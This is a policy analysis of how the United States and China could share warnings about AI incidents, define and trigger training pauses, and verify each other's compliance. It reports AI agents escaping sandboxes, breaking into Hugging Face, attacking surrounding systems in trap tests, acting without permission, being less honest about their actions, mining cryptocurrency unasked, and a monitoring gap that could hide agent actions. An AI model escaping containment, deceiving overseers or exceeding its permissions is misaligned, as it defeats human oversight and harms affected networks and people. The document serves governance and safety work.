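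The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which are open around the clock. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) notes that people often cite them as a model for a channel between adversaries. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the defence ministry, so the two offices need not match as long as both know what to do with a message. Most of their messages have been routine notices in fixed formats, under treaties that specify when to send them. Russia stopped sending most of these notices in 2023, after it suspended the New START treaty on nuclear arms, but it continued to give notice of missile launches under a 1988 agreement.

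AI has no such treaties, and it may not get them soon. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, doubts that arms control suits AI at this stage, partly because negotiators lack the data for it, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The staff of an AI centre would therefore have nothing routine to send until the two governments agreed on a list of events that trigger a warning.

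### The proposed triggers

Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that disables a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She told VOA that both countries' leaders should hear quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

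According to Yeni Şafak, Bessent had suggested discussing two dangers: uncontrollable agents, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. These could also trigger a warning. The table applies the four proposals, and the September idea of covering anything that the other country might mistake for an attack, to five invented incidents.

| Invented incident | Triolo: unauthorised access | Chan: serious harm | Sisson: research accident or deliberate attack | Bessent: uncontrollable agent or spread of weapons capabilities | Could look like an attack |
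|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An American agent enters a Chinese port's server during a test; staff stop it and find no damage | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A Chinese company's agent, in everyday use, breaks into an American hospital's network and shuts it down | Yes | Yes | Unclear: an accident, but not in research | Only if nobody can stop it | Yes |
| An agent escapes from an American laboratory and keeps copying itself to rented computers in Brazil | No: no system in either country | Not yet | Yes | Yes | Not yet |
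| A terrorist group obtains a model that can help it make a pathogen | No | Not yet | Unclear until the group attacks | Yes | No |
| A test agent tries to enter a nuclear command network, which blocks it | No: it gained no access | No | Yes, possibly straight to leaders | Only if nobody can stop it | Yes |

Triolo's trigger would cover the port case, in which silence could lead Chinese investigators to suspect espionage. Read literally, though, it is far too broad, because it might also cover an American agent that ignored an American website's ban on automated visitors, which Beijing doesn't need to know about. Limiting the trigger to systems in the other country would exclude most of these cases, but it would also exclude the break-in at Hugging Face, an American company whose service Chinese developers use to publish their models. To cover such incidents, the governments could extend the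 limited trigger to services on which many of the other country's companies depend.

Chan's trigger is the easiest to explain to a politician and would produce few alerts, but they would arrive after the damage. A hospital that has already lost its network needs help finding the cause, but a warning about the same agent a week earlier could have helped other hospitals.

To apply Sisson's division, officials have to know why something happened, and in the first hour they seldom do. A government will also not announce an attack it ordered, so her category of deliberate attacks would mostly be useful when criminals or a third country were responsible. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a military hotline that avoids part of this problem. Officials could use it to say whether an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation, according to BOL News' *US-China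 military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation*. Being able to say that an operation was still under investigation would let them call before they had an explanation.

Jiang worried about a chain reaction in which one country's defensive AI system responds automatically to suspicious activity and the other country mistakes the response for an attack. The two governments might have minutes to clear up the misunderstanding, and experts already question whether the existing military channel works in a fast crisis. The political commitment behind such a hotline is also weak, because the understanding on military AI that Bessent announced after Shenzhen does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

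Bessent's first danger, an uncontrollable agent, is a very high threshold. OpenAI's agents would not have met it in July, because the company could shut them down. The spread of weapons capabilities is hard to use as a trigger because it happens gradually as people download a model, and no log records the moment it becomes an incident. Chinese officials may also expect Washington to use this trigger to complain about Chinese models. On 20 November, Bessent said America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, The Straits Times reported. But Bessent's proposal is the only one in the table that clearly covers the terrorist group. The governments could discuss dangerous models at their regular meetings and keep the alert channel for evidence of an actual plot.

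Chinese experts have mostly asked for warning triggers without proposing what they should be. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wanted the two governments to name the responsible departments and clarify which incidents require notification. His colleague Zhou Bo wanted clear conditions for making contact. Jiang came closer to listing specific triggers. The Straits Times reported that he proposed special protection for energy, finance and healthcare, and a ban on autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems.

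The best general test is whether the other government could mistake the event for an attack, because that is the mistake the channel most needs to prevent. But the sender has to guess how suspicious the recipient will be. A short list of events that always require a warning would reduce this guesswork. It could include any unauthorised entry by an agent into the other country's power, financial, medical or military systems, any attempt to breach its nuclear command network, and any escaped agent that nobody can stop, wherever it is.

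### From a company's log to the other capital

In the port case, a warning would have to pass through six steps:

1. A monitoring program flags unusual traffic, and an engineer works out that the agent has left its sandbox.
2. The developer stops the agent and decides, probably with its lawyers, whether it has to report the event.
3. The developer sends a report to a national authority.
4. The authority finds out which country owns the affected system and compares the event with the agreed threshold.
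5. Officials responsible for foreign policy and intelligence clear a message, and the channel's staff translate and send it.
6. The office in Beijing confirms receipt and warns the port.

A faster hotline between Washington and Beijing would shorten only the last two steps. In the Hugging Face case, most of the delay came at the beginning, because OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July. American officials would have had nothing to tell Beijing before then, even with a perfect hotline. The end of the process can also fail, and nearly did when OpenAI sent its warning about the Medicare portal to a public mailbox in Australia.

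The third step is missing from much of the present system, so Triolo wants domestic reporting duties to come first. He told VOA that both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Reporting to the federal government is voluntary for American developers, and in China the duty to report falls mainly on whoever runs the damaged network. In the port case, the port might therefore report an intruder to Beijing while Washington knew nothing about the agent.

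The companies could warn each other directly. Stanciuc mentions a Nikkei report that the American side intended to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. An engineer in California could then send technical details to an engineer in Hangzhou within hours, without waiting for the two governments. But a company cannot speak for its government, and the Chinese authorities would still want to know whether the US government had ordered the intrusion.

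Writing reporting laws could take years, and Elmgren and Koh would rather start building a channel now. At a Brookings event in October, Chan suggested "selective sharing", in which the two sides exchange limited information about worrying incidents, including some that are already public, and share more over time, China Daily reported. They could start with the Hugging Face incident, since OpenAI and outside investigators have published so much about it, and find out where they disagree without revealing secrets. The governments can therefore open a channel before the laws exist, but neither could keep a promise to report every incident above a threshold without requiring its own companies to report incidents.

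### What a first message would contain

A first message should be short enough to send before the investigation is finished. For the port case, it might contain:

- the time the event began, and whether it is still going on;
- the systems the agent reached and what it did there, as far as the logs show;
- its status in Jiang's terms: accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation;
- the internet addresses or other signs by which the port can recognise the agent's traffic;
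- any action the sender wants the recipient to take;
- a named contact and the time of the next message.

Neither side would include model parameters, training methods or a full account of how the agent got out in a warning. If the American government had learned of the event by spying on someone's network, it would conceal that. Chinese officials would probably leave out a developer's work for the armed forces. Each side might also be reluctant to say which files an agent had copied, especially if its own intelligence services wanted to read them.

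Software flaws are the hardest case. If the agent got in through an unknown flaw in a common program, China needs to know about the flaw to protect its other ports, but Chinese hackers could use the information against ports elsewhere until the maker repaired the program. Chinese rules from 2021 also hinder warnings from China, because they restrict companies from sharing details of unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. The government sending the warning could report the flaw to the maker and tell the other government only which program to disconnect.

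Triolo thought the channel could remain useful when tensions were high, but that whether it lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. If an official in either capital leaked a notice before the company involved had told its customers, companies would have a reason to report less next time.

The two countries have not settled what should trigger an alert or what should follow one. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that they lack a common understanding of how to respond, so one could still misread a technical event as an attack. No government would agree to stop defending its networks in response to an alert it could not yet check, but the recipient could at least confirm receipt, warn the affected operator and keep the notice confidential for an agreed time. The sender could promise an update within a day.

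### How many alerts are too many

Suppose, hypothetically, that American companies report 400 AI events a year to their government, and 4 of them matter to China. With a loose threshold for warning China, officials would pass on more of those 4 events than with a strict one, but also more of the other 396.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Important events that lead to an alert | 90% of 4, or 3.6 | 70% of 4, or 2.8 |
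| Other events that lead to an alert | 10% of 396, or 39.6 | 1% of 396, or about 4 |
| Total alerts a year | About 43 | About 7 |
| Share of alerts that matter | About 1 in 12 | About 40% |
| Important events missed in ten years | 4 of 40 | 12 of 40 |

Under the loose threshold, 11 of every 12 alerts concern unimportant events. The threshold filters out nine in ten of these events, but there are 99 of them for each important one, so the remaining tenth still produces most of the alerts. A minister in Beijing who received 43 calls a year would soon let a deputy answer them. With the strict threshold, the minister would get a call every seven or eight weeks and would have good reason to take it, but over ten years Washington would fail to report 12 important events.

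The governments could use both thresholds, with a different kind of alert for each. Each of the 7 events above the strict threshold would lead to a phone call between duty officers, who could wake someone senior. If those 7 are also above the loose threshold, about 36 others remain, and each would lead to a written notice by the next working day. Only about 1 in 46 of those notices would concern an important event, which is tolerable for a message that a technician can read in ten minutes. Together, the calls and notices would cover 90% of the important events, the same share as the loose threshold alone. An attempt on a nuclear command network would go straight to the leaders, as Sisson proposed.

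The written notices would also help the two offices learn each other's formats and habits, since they would come about three times a month. This fits the argument by Kelly and colleagues that the governments need a habit of talking before a crisis. Recipients could also reply that a reported event was more serious than the sender had realised. The port's owners might know, for instance, that the server an American agent entered also controls the cranes.

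Grading does nothing about events that companies never report. If American companies fail to report another 4 important events a year, the strict threshold catches 2.8 of 8, or 35%, and the loose one catches 45%. Full reporting would raise the strict threshold's share back to 70%, so in this example a better domestic reporting law would help more than a looser threshold for warning the other government.

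The threshold would also need regular revision as companies run more agents. If the number of reported events rose to 4,000 a year and still only 4 of them were important, the strict threshold would produce about 43 alerts, as many as the loose one did before. Only about 1 in 15 of those alerts would be important.

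## What counts as pausing training, and what should trigger it?

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced that the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) called this a delay, and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) called it a pause. UA.News' Chinese-language *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* used both tuichi (推迟), "postpone", and zanting (暂停), "pause". According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Amodei considers a pause in AI development impractical and undesirable, and prefers to talk of slowing down.

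If Washington and Beijing agreed that a developer must pause training after a serious incident, a company could claim to have complied by finishing its current run and starting the next one six weeks late, or by stopping one experiment for an afternoon.

### What a developer can stop

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. A treaty that restricted only pretraining would now miss most of the computing used for training. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian of the research organisation GovAI cites estimates of how OpenAI and Anthropic divide their combined computing. Pretraining's share falls from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% in late 2026, while the share for post-training, which includes reinforcement learning (RL), rises from about 5% to 55%.

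Reinforcement learning (RL) rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Agents practise with tools at this stage, so an agent can escape months before any customer uses it. Employees then start using the model for their own work, which may include building its successor. OpenAI paused internal use separately in July, when it withdrew a long-running model from staff after finding failures that its earlier tests had missed (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). Public release comes last. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a process in which a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to outside customers.

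Suppose a company is three weeks into an eight-week RL run. If it stops the run and intends to resume after repairing the sandbox, it has paused training. If it continues with half the chips, it has slowed training. If it abandons the model, it has halted training. If it finishes the run but keeps the model from customers, it has withheld a release without stopping training.

Withholding a model from release does little to slow its developer, because staff can still use it to build the next one. It may slow rivals more, since Chinese companies learn from American models once they are public, partly by training on their answers (distillation). ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore predicts that longer release delays would preserve the American lead and perhaps widen it.

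Some delays are not deliberate. Tencent said in November that its next model would be late, and EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) links delays at Chinese companies to American export controls. If every late model counted as a pause, Beijing could present a chip shortage as restraint. A useful definition would require a decision to stop work under way or postpone work with a set start date, a safety reason, and a condition for going ahead. Anthropic's postponed start would qualify, but only if the November date was real.

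### What the companies stopped in 2026

| Case | Scope | Trigger | Length | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | RL on the latest models meant for deployment | The Hugging Face break-in and early evidence about Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, largest planned RL run | One run for future versions of Astra | The same | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
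| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk RL environments | No single trigger known; disclosed a month after the three company break-ins | Several weeks | Not known |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | An agent reached the internet on 20 September | 11 days, to 1 October | Attempts by other agents to break out, followed by repairs |
| Anthropic, next model | Start of pretraining | A higher internal standard; no incident | At least six weeks, to January | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress |
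| GPT-6.1 Astra (not a training pause) | Public release | More deception and unauthorised action in tests | Permanent for this version | None; OpenAI hopes to reuse the base model |

OpenAI's summer pause covered different work for different lengths of time. After tracing the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, the company stopped running frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It restored limited code execution fairly quickly. It stopped RL for two weeks only on its latest models intended for deployment, while its largest planned run waited longer. Smaller training runs, other research and the products customers were using continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

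It is hard to say when that pause ended. On 18 August, OpenAI described the two-week stop as already complete. The large run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. If an official in Beijing had asked whether OpenAI had resumed training in late August, either yes or no could have been a truthful answer.

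Anthropic's position that month was just as easy to misread. On 14 August it said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August it disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An environment is a set of tasks with tools and scoring. The two statements can both be true because a model can keep training in other environments while one is closed.

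The September pause was wider because it also covered evaluations and any use of tools by OpenAI's most capable models. It ended after 11 days, on 1 October, when OpenAI resumed RL and internal use of its frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company didn't announce this until 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported, so for three weeks outsiders could reasonably have believed that the pause was still on.

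The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra became public during that pause, but OpenAI told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was not among those paused. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the newspaper's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further, so cancelling the release did not pause training.

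The conditions for restarting are the weakest part of these cases, because each company set its own and judged for itself whether it had met them. Poorly chosen conditions can let the same problem recur, as in early July, when agents reached the internet again a day after OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations.

OpenAI tested more thoroughly in September. It set teams of agents to break out of its research systems, and they reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services. The company fixed these weaknesses before it restarted. It reported finding no remaining route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but a harder route may have remained.

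OpenAI had measured its models' propensity separately, using traps in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of these tests, and Astra in none. The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse than Astra at staying within its permissions. A good result therefore supports restarting work on the model that achieved it, but gives much less support for restarting work on its successor.

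### Five triggers and the warnings of May

Some of OpenAI's agents had reached the internet without permission by 26 May, more than six weeks before the main attack on Hugging Face. A good trigger would have stopped the work between those two events.

A capability threshold would probably not have triggered a pause. The agents that took part in the attack were below OpenAI's highest threshold, and Astra, the first model the company rated Critical for hacking, was not involved. Timing is also a problem, because testers can't measure a model's abilities until it has been trained. Once one of a developer's models crosses a threshold, its later models probably will too, so a rule that simply stopped training at that point would stop it for good. OpenAI responded to Astra's rating by strengthening its safeguards, then released the model.

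Amodei's legislative proposals handle this better by tying each level of ability to a safety standard. Authorities could stop a company from training or deploying a model that reached a level without meeting its standard. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed something similar within hours of his essay. They want to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raise that limit as safety methods improve. A company would have to show it could manage the risks of the next level before moving up. This is close to Liu's graded responses, but UA.News found nothing in the proposal about what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

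OpenAI suggests measuring intelligence by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Better models score lower. The score depends on which text the testers choose and how they divide it into pieces, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that laboratories calculate it differently. An American score on English text and a Chinese score on Chinese text would be even harder to compare, so the two countries would need a common secret test in both languages.

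An incident is a simpler trigger, and it could have worked in May if the definition included harmless escapes. But a developer that must pause after every incident has a reason not to look for incidents. An OpenAI rule now limits this problem by making pauses short and routine. When the company's monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule depends on monitoring, which the company estimates adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

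If a missing safety case triggers a pause, the developer must show that training is safe, instead of others having to show that it is dangerous. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed requiring structured safety documents before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run.

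卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* sets out the procedure. A written case must cover the model's alignment training, isolation and monitoring. Someone from another team writes a dissent identifying weaknesses in the argument, and the training team replies. The case then goes to the chief scientist and senior leaders from research and safety, each of whom can veto the run. If staff do not acknowledge a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If a new flaw may have invalidated the case, the company must start its plan for pausing every affected run.

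This trigger fits the events of May best. Any safety case for those runs would have assumed that agents could not reach the internet, and on 26 May that assumption turned out to be false. The trigger would have applied without anyone having to decide whether looking for a missing file online was dangerous.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, however, that OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and that its guidelines cover only RL. Everyone with a veto also works for the company. Months before the July attack, two employees warned OpenAI's executives that it was not monitoring new models properly during testing. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman write in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* that the executives disregarded them to meet release dates. A veto might have given such warnings more force, but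 only if its holder was willing to delay a release.

A compute limit avoids judgements of this kind, because engineers can estimate how much computing a run needs before it starts. MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 would ban training above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. A common estimate of a run's computing is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or pieces of training text. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which Fudan used in its copying experiment, on about 15 trillion tokens. By this estimate, the training took roughly 6 × 10^24 operations, six times MIRI's limit, and the model has been free to download since 2024. The limit would therefore stop frontier training altogether, as MIRI intends. It would have prevented the July attack only because the models involved would not have been trained.

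A higher limit on computing would permit frontier training and be a poor guide to danger, because better methods can produce more capable models with the same computing, and even a small agent, ROME, mined cryptocurrency without anyone asking it to. Amodei mentions limiting the computing that companies devote to improving capabilities, but prefers thresholds based on what a model can do.

The last candidate is a competitor's position, which mostly works as a reason not to pause. Anthropic once promised to stop training powerful models if their abilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The company worries that if only careful developers stop, careless ones will take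 the lead. But this condition would not have stopped anything in May, and it suits an agreement between rivals badly, because if each side waits until it is safely ahead, at most one can pause.

Of these triggers, a failed safety case and an unauthorised escape would have given the earliest warning with the least disruption. They also work well together, because an escape shows that some claim in the safety case was false, and the safety case records in advance what the developer counts as an escape.

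### How large a lead is enough?

Most of the American argument is about an industry-wide slowdown, a much bigger step than stopping one company's training run. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter on "pacing". Fist and Khan quote its request that the US government back an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories were asking for the means to slow down later if AI began to improve itself too quickly, not for an immediate stop.

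Amodei went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that capabilities had advanced so fast since the summer that developers had to slow down and let safety work catch up. But he wrote that democracies could slow only by the length of their lead over China, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if they slowed by more. He therefore wanted to keep that lead as large as possible.

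His second essay, in November, turned this into proposals for Congress. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and the regulator could extend the wait. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait. It has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others, Mynavi News reported.

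Critics doubt that this hurts Anthropic much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic's October share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and that the company's new products had come out as usual. Smaller research runs also continue and will make up some of the lost time. Still, Anthropic delayed its next model without waiting for a rival to do the same, which a purely competitive company would probably not have done.

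Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, objects that the delay is far too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and no American lead is nearly that long. He would pause research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing.

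Qian has a different objection to Amodei's condition. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. She thinks no lead will ever feel sufficient, because every Chinese strength becomes a reason to keep going. Americans worry, for instance, that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but China lacks the advanced chips needed to use that power for computing. They also worry about researchers returning to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

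Her examples weaken the case that China is about to overtake the US, but a cautious official could answer that public tests do not show what a rival is hiding. That is a reason to allow a margin for error, which can be stated as a number. Without a number, American officials could always say their lead was too small and postpone a slowdown. If they said they would accept one with a lead of, say, six months on an agreed set of tests, others could at least check whether the condition had been met.

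ChinaTalk gives some estimates that could help to set one. Chinese models trail the best public American ones by about seven months, and the true gap may be nine months because American companies delay releasing new models. American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which alone should put them about 13 months ahead. The gap appears to be smaller than that because Chinese laboratories copy American work and follow it in other ways.

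Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling would be worth a little over three months. If that relationship held, American companies would lose about three months of their lead by giving up half their computing. They could also slow for longer than the lead itself if Chinese companies, with fewer new American models to learn from, slowed as well. If the Chinese closed the gap by half a month for every month the Americans stood still, a seven-month lead would last 14 months. These are rough estimates, but even 14 months is short of the many years Lifland wants. If he is right about how much time safety requires, the United States cannot provide it alone.

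American companies may not be able to arrange a slowdown among themselves either. Competitors who agree to limit what they produce may be breaking antitrust law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A new law could allow one, but Donald Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, also doesn't think the industry should slow down.

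Anthropic suggested in June that a global mechanism might slow or pause AI development. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company wanted the leading laboratories to take part and to be able to show credibly that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine he did not think this was a genuine call to slow down.

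### Beijing's answer

The Chinese government has rejected American calls for a slowdown while warning about many of the same dangers. To Chinese officials, Amodei's proposal can look like a request to stay behind. He wants American companies to slow down only as much as their lead over China allows, and he wants the US government to protect that lead, including by keeping advanced chips from China. A Chinese official could agree with everything he writes about risk and still see no reason to help.

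A slowdown has some supporters in China. Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the March 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months, but he does not set policy. Chinese developers also have less to gain from a formal slowdown while chip shortages are already delaying their models.

China has binding rules for part of the training stage. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to use lawful sources of training data, protect personal information and train the people who label the data. The regulator can order a company to suspend a service that breaks the rules. But these rules cover data and labelling. They do not specify when a developer should stop a training run because of an agent's behaviour, and they do not apply to models that are never offered to the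 public. The AI Safety Governance Framework recommends safety checks during training, but it is not binding.

### Outsiders inside the company

American companies have started to give outside evaluators access, though no federal law requires it. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to "embedded" evaluators, independent experts with nearly the same access as employees, and Altman promised to match this. Amodei compares this to banking, where regulators work alongside a bank's staff.

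On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the task, they can see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can question researchers. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months. The team will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether hard tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI would notice the reasoning behind it.

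thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of what Altman promised. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. It may, however, say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

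These evaluators can report a problem, but the published terms give them no power to stop a run or prevent a restart. Amodei's proposals for Congress would give a public authority the power to stop training. China already has regulators with strong powers over companies, but it has no comparable outside evaluators inside its laboratories. A credible pause needs both outside evaluators and a public authority that can stop training, and each country could add the part it lacks without copying the other's system.

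### A sample clause

IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its dialogue with Beijing to develop joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities. The following clause illustrates what such guidelines could require of developers in both countries.

1. Scope: the developer stops RL, evaluations and internal use with tools for the model involved, and for every equally capable model on the same systems. Pretraining and existing products may continue unless they share the fault.
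2. Trigger: an AI system reaches an outside network or person without permission, a safety claim on which the run depends proves false, or staff cannot dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes.
3. Decision-maker: the staff on duty stop the work, and no manager may overrule them. A senior executive with no responsibility for release dates decides when to restart, and needs the written agreement of an outside assessor.
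4. Duration: the pause lasts until the developer passes the restart test. The developer tells its national authority within one day of stopping and within one day of restarting.
5. Restart test: the developer has repaired the cause. After the last repair, its strongest available model fails to break out in an agreed number of attempts, and the model involved stays within its permissions when a test gives it the chance to exceed them.

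The incident behind OpenAI's September pause would have met the trigger on 20 September, when an agent got past the company's internet controls and queried an outside chatbot, even though the agent did no known damage. A pause under the clause would have been close in scope to the one OpenAI chose, and the release of GPT-6.1 Astra would have remained a separate decision.

Under the clause, an assessor would have had to be satisfied before OpenAI restarted training, and the US government would have known by 2 October that training had resumed, three weeks before the public did. Instead, OpenAI decided alone to resume on 1 October, six weeks before it signed up its embedded evaluators. METR and Redwood Research had reviewed its internal systems in a pilot earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors.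 OpenAI told them it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs by 22 October.

The agreed number of attempts would need to account for how many agents run at once. If agents make 300 independent attempts to escape and all of them fail, the developer can be about 95% confident that the chance of success is below 1% per attempt. But with 1,200 agents working at once, as they did in July, a 1% chance for each would mean about 12 escapes. To bring the expected number down to one, the developer would need about 3,600 failed attempts in a row. OpenAI might have managed this within its 11 days, since agents work quickly, but after every successful escape it would have had to make another repair and restart the count.

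A clause like this would stop only the affected models at one company, for a reason that can be confirmed from the company's own records. Both Trump and Beijing could therefore accept it without changing their position on a general slowdown. The two countries would find it harder to agree on the outside assessor. A Chinese developer would probably choose a state-backed laboratory, and American officials would question its independence. Chinese officials could raise the same objection to an assessor that an American company had selected and could dismiss.

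## Can either side check how the other applies the terms?

On 16 June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai published the parameters of its model GLM-5.2, which allowed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, to examine the model on its own computers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) was ready 22 days after the release. If Z.ai had paused training of its next model during those three weeks, CAISI would probably not have known unless the company announced it.

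### What an outsider can see

An American tester can put a forbidden file within reach of an open Chinese model, run the model thousands of times and count how often it opens the file. A Chinese tester can't do this with the best American models, because their developers keep the parameters secret. Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict access to their products in China, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). A tester who gained access anyway would be testing a version with the company's filters on, and the company could read the test questions.

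Even when a developer publishes a model, the other side can check only part of what makes an agent dangerous. The files do not show which passwords and tools the developer gives its own agents, or what its unreleased models can do.

Security incidents often leave traces on the victim's systems. Hugging Face detected its intruders, and outside researchers found the agents' posts on the German wiki. But the traces may not show who was running the agent, and some incidents, such as ROME's cryptocurrency mining, leave no traces abroad.

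A training pause is the hardest of the three to detect, because customers keep using the existing products, the data centre keeps drawing power, and a model may be late for other reasons. The public learned of OpenAI's 1 October restart only three weeks later.

### Ways to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways for rival states to check large-scale AI work, three using equipment and three relying on people. It concludes that states could eventually verify compliance with confidence, but engineers have yet to build many of the tools or test them against a determined cheat. The study is a working paper from the American research organisation RAND and had not yet been peer reviewed. The table combines its main methods with others that researchers and governments have proposed.

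| Method | What it can show | How ready it is | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records kept by the AI chips | Which work a chip did | Some security features exist; versions that rivals could trust do not | Models, data and code, if the protection fails |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared work | Needs development | The same |
| Power meters | Whether a large training run is probably under way | Tested in simulation | How heavily a site is working, and when |
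| Training records | Which model a company trained, when and on what data | Companies have records; ways to prove them genuine need research | Data, code and training methods |
| Physical inspection | Which chips are present and whether they are on | Possible now, with permission | The site's equipment and layout |
| Shared tests | What a model can do and tends to do | In use on open models | Test questions and the model's weaknesses |
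| Outside evaluators | Internal behaviour, monitoring and restart conditions | Beginning at American companies | Much of what employees can see |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden runs and unreported incidents | Nearly ready | Whatever the employee knows |

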